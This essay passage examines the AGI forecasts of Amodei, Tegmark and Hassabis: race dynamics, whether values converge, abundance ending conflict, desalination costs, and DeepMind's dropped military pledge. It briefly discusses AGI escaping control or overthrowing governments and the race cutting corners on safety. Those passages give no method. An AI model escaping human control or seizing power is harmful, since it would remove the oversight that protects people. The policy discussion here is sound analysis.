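Max Tegmark, who runs an AI safety research group at MIT, raised a more basic objection in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He argued that if the West races to build AGI, China will too, and both will cut corners on safety. He calls this a "suicide race" because, unlike in an arms race, both sides lose as soon as either one finishes, since people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. If he is right, there would be no benefits to share.

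Tegmark wants countries to push ahead with "tool AI", controllable systems that do specific jobs, and hold back AGI until its makers can give quantitative safety guarantees. He thinks tool AI can deliver almost everything people are excited about, so waiting a couple of decades longer for AGI would be worth it. Amodei's forecast for medicine implies that people would lose much more by waiting than Tegmark thinks. Amodei expects the tenfold speedup to come from AI that runs the whole research process, and he describes AlphaFold, the sort of tool Tegmark has in mind, as narrow.

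In January 2026, Amodei answered proposals of this kind in general terms, calling it "fundamentally untenable" to stop or substantially slow AI because authoritarian countries would keep going if democracies stopped. He preferred to deny those countries chips for a few years, so that democracies could use the lead to build more carefully. Tegmark had already told commenters on his post that no treaty was needed, since neither the American government nor the Chinese Communist Party would want a company to build something that could overthrow it. Tegmark's argument holds only if both governments believe that AGI would escape their control, because a government that thinks it can stay in charge still has a reason to race.

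Amodei may have moved closer to Tegmark's position since then. On 3 December 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle de nouveau à ralentir le développement de l'IA* (Puel, 2026) reported that he was again calling for AI development to slow down.

### Whether values converge

Although he grants that not everyone will share his vision's values, Amodei argues at the end of *Machines of Loving Grace* that many attempts to imagine a good world end up in roughly the same place. The argument goes like this:

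1. Most people agree that children shouldn't die of diseases we can prevent. From there it is easy to agree that everyone's children have an equal right to protection, and that people should work together to provide it.
2. Few people dispute that those who hurt others unnecessarily should be punished. It is a small step to say that punishment should be consistent.
3. People also want to run their own lives.
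4. Followed to their logical conclusion, these intuitions lead to the rule of law, democracy and Enlightenment values.

He adds that such intuitions build on one another in a way that destructive impulses often don't. He thinks humanity was already moving in this direction, at least as a statistical tendency, and that AI could get it there faster.

People can accept every premise and still disagree. Both sides of the abortion debate think it is wrong to hurt others unnecessarily, but they disagree about whether a fetus counts as one of the others. In the town of ten, supporters of assisted dying appeal to autonomy, while opponents may want to protect sick people from pressure to die. The argument works better for procedures, since all ten residents might agree to vote and to respect the result. That would keep the peace, but it would not satisfy the losers.

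Researchers have used the World Values Survey, which has put similar questions to people in many countries since 1981, to test whether values converge. In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* (2005), Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used its data to show that people in richer societies put more weight on self-expression, which includes tolerance, personal freedom and having a say in decisions. They argue that people who no longer worry about survival care more about choosing how to live, and then demand democracy. Amodei similarly thinks that people want more self-expression once their other needs are met. But an earlier study by Inglehart and Wayne Baker (2000) found that Protestant, Orthodox, Islamic and Confucian traditions left lasting differences between societies, even after accounting for economic development, so countries' values could move in the same direction without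 getting closer together.

Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev tested convergence more directly in *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024). Using answers from more than 400,000 people in 76 countries, collected in seven waves between 1981 and 2022, they found that national values had grown further apart overall. Countries diverged most on tolerance and self-expression, especially rich Western countries from the rest of the world. These values are close to the autonomy that Amodei counts among the intuitions that are "hard to argue with".

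Some of their results support Amodei's expectation that values will converge. Countries with similar incomes held similar values throughout the 40 years, so poor countries might come to share more of the West's values if they caught up economically. However, neighboring countries also became more alike over time, which suggests that regional culture matters as well as income. If AI enriches the West first, as he expects, values could diverge further before they converge. The comparison is also between national averages, so two countries could have the same average view on abortion while the people in each remained bitterly divided.

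Even if rising incomes bring values together, they would probably take much longer than Amodei's 5 to 10 years to do so. Inglehart argued that people form their basic values when young and mostly keep them, so a society's values change largely as younger generations replace older ones. If people lived to 150, that replacement would take far longer.

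## How Demis Hassabis expects abundance to end zero-sum conflict

Hassabis thinks much human conflict comes from scarcity, so if AI supplied enough for everyone, people would have less to fight about. Altman made a similar claim about growth and democracy, but Hassabis applies it to conflict in general. Amodei hopes that people's values will converge, but Hassabis's argument could work even if they don't.

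### Root-node problems and the water example

Hassabis pictures knowledge as a tree in which solving what he calls root-node problems opens up new branches of research. *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) gives protein folding as an example. Over several decades, biologists had worked out about 150,000 protein structures by experiment. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on these and, over a year, used it to predict the structures of all 200 million known proteins. A protein's shape largely determines what it does, so the predictions help researchers discover drugs and understand disease.

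By radical abundance, Hassabis means that resources would no longer be so scarce that one person's gain is another's loss, though he uses the term more loosely in interviews. In June 2025 he told WIRED that curing terrible diseases and finding new energy sources were root-node problems, and that he expected the flourishing from AGI to begin in 2030 (Burleigh, 2025, *Top Google exec says AI will rival humans in just 5 years*).

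His favorite example is fresh water. The argument has five steps, and politics matters more in the later ones:

| Step | What it mainly depends on |
|---|---|
| AI helps scientists master fusion or find better batteries and superconductors | Technology |
| Energy becomes nearly free | Technology, then who owns the plants and what they charge |
| Removing salt from seawater becomes cheap | Technology |
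| The water reaches everyone who needs it | Politics |
| People stop fighting over water | Politics |

Even the technical steps are harder than Hassabis suggests. Cheap fuel does not make electricity free. Most of the cost of nuclear power, for example, already comes from building and running the plants, not from uranium.

Free electricity would not make water free either. A modern desalination plant uses roughly 3.5 kilowatt-hours to produce a cubic meter of fresh water. If electricity costs 10 cents a kilowatt-hour and a cubic meter of water costs 90 cents in total, free electricity would cut the cost of the water to 55 cents. Someone who uses 50 cubic meters a year at home would then pay about $28, which most people could afford. But a ton of wheat takes around 1,000 cubic meters to grow, so a farmer using only this water would spend $550 on a crop that sold for roughly $250 in 2024. Cheap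 energy would therefore help much more with drinking water than with irrigation, which uses far more of the world's fresh water. Robots that built the plants cheaply, as Altman expects, would bring the farmer's water bill closer to the price of the crop.

Hassabis told Lex Fridman, in *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, that all countries with a coast could use desalination if it were cheap. A landlocked country would also need a neighbor to agree to a pipeline, and neighbors don't always make deals that would benefit both. In 2021, Israel and Jordan agreed in principle that Jordan would supply solar power and Israel would send back up to 200 million cubic meters of desalinated water a year. The technology existed and Jordan badly needed the water, but Jordan refused to sign the final agreement in November 2023, during the war in Gaza.

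### The objection that the West is already rich

Steven Levy, who interviewed Hassabis for WIRED, objected that the West already has extraordinary abundance and does not distribute it fairly. He also said that big problems need resolve more than answers, since people already know how to fix climate change and don't do it. Hassabis agreed that people have been bad at collaborating. He said they are destroying natural habitats partly because protecting them would take sacrifices they don't want to make. But he thought radical abundance would change people's behavior because they would no longer feel they were in a zero-sum game, and he gave the water example to explain why.

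This is a good answer to the point about resolve. If clean energy costs less than coal, a country can cut its emissions without asking anyone to give up much. Hassabis told Perrigo that he didn't expect collective action on climate to come quickly enough, and that only more technology would solve the problem. But even cheap solutions require some resolve. The measles vaccine dates from 1963 and costs a dollar or two a dose in poor countries, yet the World Health Organization estimated that measles killed 107,500 people in 2023.

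Hassabis's reply does not answer the point about fairness. Perrigo had raised the same problem in April, pointing out that people could still amass wealth by mining asteroids and that land is finite. Hassabis answered that he meant a world that isn't zero-sum "at least from a resource perspective", and that politics would have to deal with people who still wanted power. He admitted he hadn't spent much time on how societies would redistribute wealth, and said he probably should.

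In August 2025, Hassabis told the Guardian that society had to make sure the gains were distributed fairly, but that this was more of a political question. The head of an AI company can reasonably think that he should not decide how countries share their wealth. But his forecast that everyone will flourish then depends on politicians ensuring a fair distribution, and he gives no particular reason to expect that they will. They may also have little time to do so, as he predicted in the same interview that the change would be "10 times bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and maybe 10 times faster" (Crouse, 2025, *AI Will Be '10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution'*).

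### Whether plenty makes people less selfish

The history of rich countries gives Hassabis some support. According to the OECD, its mostly rich members spent an average of about 21% of GDP on public social programs in 2022, up from less than 10% around 1960, as they grew richer. But foreign aid from the main donor countries fell from about 0.5% of their national income in the early 1960s to 0.33% in 2024, although the amount of money grew. This record suggests that a country's abundance is more likely to reach its own poor than people in other countries.

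*Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of U.S. Political Differences* (2023), by Sahil Chinoy, Nathan Nunn, Sandra Sequeira and colleagues, came closer to testing the psychology. The researchers asked about 20,400 US residents whether gains for one group, such as an income or ethnic group, tend to come at the expense of others. They also asked about the lives of respondents' parents and earlier ancestors. Respondents tended to think in less zero-sum terms if their families had moved up economically or immigrated to the US, and in more zero-sum terms if their ancestors had been enslaved. In data from other countries, the researchers found that people who grew up during faster economic growth were less likely to believe that people get rich only at others' expense.

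Growth seems to go with less zero-sum thinking, as Hassabis would predict. But zero-sum thinking is a belief about how the world works, and someone can hold it without being selfish. In the US survey, people who thought in more zero-sum terms were more likely to support both redistribution and tighter limits on immigration. If abundance weakened the belief, Americans might welcome more immigrants but be less willing to tax the rich. That could make it harder to distribute the gains fairly, which Hassabis leaves to politics.

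The study also doesn't show how people would think if AI created abundance. Its results are correlations from an economy in which most families moved up by working. Someone who lives on a dividend from an AI fund may be rich but have no way to move up, and may well conclude that whoever owns the AI is winning at everyone else's expense. The result for descendants of enslaved people is consistent with this. Enslaved people lived in a country that was growing richer, but they had neither freedom nor a share of what they produced.

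DeepMind had earlier tested a much simpler version of the idea on AI agents. DeepMind's researchers had two teams compete to gather virtual apples and armed them with virtual lasers, according to The Washington Times (2018). The scarcer the apples were, the more aggressive the agents became. But collecting apples was the agents' only goal, so the experiment did not test motives that more apples could not satisfy.

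### Disputes that extra supply cannot settle

Hassabis told Fridman that abundance would remove one big cause of conflict, but that other "human foibles" would remain. How much abundance reduces conflict therefore depends on what people are fighting about.

If two villages are fighting over a well, a second well may settle the matter. Jews and Muslims also dispute a hilltop in Jerusalem, which Jews call the Temple Mount and Muslims call the Haram al-Sharif. A second hilltop wouldn't settle that dispute, because worshippers of both faiths hold this one sacred. A dispute over abortion law, like the one over assisted dying in the town of ten, isn't about an object that could be copied.

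Offering money can make such disputes worse. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (2007), by Jeremy Ginges and three colleagues, reports a survey that asked Israeli settlers and Palestinian refugees about possible peace deals. Adding a large payment increased anger and support for violence among people who regarded what they would give up as sacred. A symbolic concession from the other side, of little material value, reduced their opposition. The deals were hypothetical, but the answers suggest that a rich world could not end such conflicts simply by paying people.

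Hassabis suggests sport and games as an outlet for some of the conflict that abundance wouldn't end. He told Fridman that football channels tribal feelings into something healthy, and that chess taught him to care more about improving than about beating the other player. Caring about improvement partly solves the problem of positional goods, since any number of people can get better at chess even though only one can be champion. Neither idea helps with a dispute like the one over abortion.

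Hassabis has had to choose between conflicting values himself. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, he got the company to pledge never to use DeepMind's technology for military or weapons purposes. By 2025 the pledge was no longer in force, and Google was selling services that included DeepMind's AI to militaries, including those of the US and Israel. Perrigo asked Hassabis whether he had compromised for the chance to build AGI, and he replied, "No, I don't think so."

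One reason Hassabis gave was that the world had become more dangerous, and he no longer took it for granted that democratic values would win. Another was that working with governments would help DeepMind work with regulated industries such as health care. And since anyone can use open-source models for anything, he wanted DeepMind to concentrate on areas where it was the best in the world, such as cyber defense and biosecurity, and he called this a moral duty. He said DeepMind's principles had not changed, because they had always required benefits to substantially outweigh harms.

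That last claim is hard to accept. A rule to weigh benefits against harms allows military work whenever the benefits look large enough, but a promise never to do such work forbids it regardless. His argument about defending democracies is stronger, and many people would agree with it. But someone who joined DeepMind because of the pledge and someone who wants the best AI to defend their country cannot both get their way, however much computing power Google has. The work has also grown beyond his examples. According to Huxiu's *DeepMind伦理学家Iason Gabriel* (2026), Google has agreed to let the US military use its AI for any lawful government purpose.

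In 2020, Iason Gabriel, a political philosopher at DeepMind, argued that the hardest part of alignment is deciding who chooses the values to put into a machine. He also argued that no one should impose a single set of values on a society whose members reasonably disagree.

### What Hassabis added in 2026

By 2026 Hassabis was more insistent that the benefits be shared widely, but not much more specific about how to do it. In an interview at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published in June, he said the benefits had to reach everyone rather than "a few companies or even a few nations". He asked, "but how's that going to be done?" and said the world needed concrete answers now. He thought a world that was no longer zero-sum would need a new type of economic system, probably one that nobody had tried.

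The one concrete mechanism Hassabis describes is in medicine. Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that Alphabet spun out of DeepMind, would earn money by curing diseases that affect rich countries. If AI cut the cost of discovering a drug from billions of dollars to tens of millions or less, the company could then develop cures for neglected diseases without needing a return. For example, a budget of $100 million a year would pay for one drug every 20 years at $2 billion each, but five drugs a year at $20 million each.

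DeepMind has already done something like this by giving AlphaFold's predictions away. Hassabis said three million researchers in 190 countries use them, including some working on neglected diseases. But putting a database online costs far less than testing, making and delivering drugs. *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Isomorphic's cancer drugs were still in preclinical trials in February. The plan is also charity, so patients in poor countries would depend on the company's continued goodwill.

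Other people at DeepMind are working on broader answers. *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026) evaluates eleven policies for managing economic disruption, partly by whether they give people more say as well as more money. The essay appears on the site of the DeepMind Institute, a platform for debate about AGI that launched in September with Hassabis as one of three directors. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, notes that the institute's essays do not represent Google's official view, so this one doesn't commit Google or Hassabis to any of the policies.

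Hassabis's view on meaning has hardly changed. He told Perrigo in 2025 that society needed great new philosophers to think about purpose, and he made the same appeal at Stanford. The philosopher Stephen Cave (2026) takes up part of that task in *Principles for a New Utopianism*, an essay for the institute. He argues that if AGI is to transform society, people must first decide which transformations they want. The disagreements over abortion and military AI would return when people tried to decide.

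Hassabis was already pessimistic about international cooperation in February 2025, when he told Axios that rules for AI work only if most nations agree to them, and that the world's record on climate "doesn't bode well" (*Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*, 2025). At Stanford he said he would have preferred to build AGI in a shared research facility like CERN, the European physics laboratory, even if it took perhaps ten years longer. Instead, companies and countries are racing, and any lab that takes extra time over safety gives an advantage to one that doesn't. He now wants governments to introduce regulation that can adapt quickly.

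The race to AGI is difficult to explain as a fight over scarce resources. Hassabis called it probably the most ferocious competition there has ever been, and it involves some of the richest companies in history. Part of what they want is to reach AGI first, which only one of them can do no matter how rich they all become.
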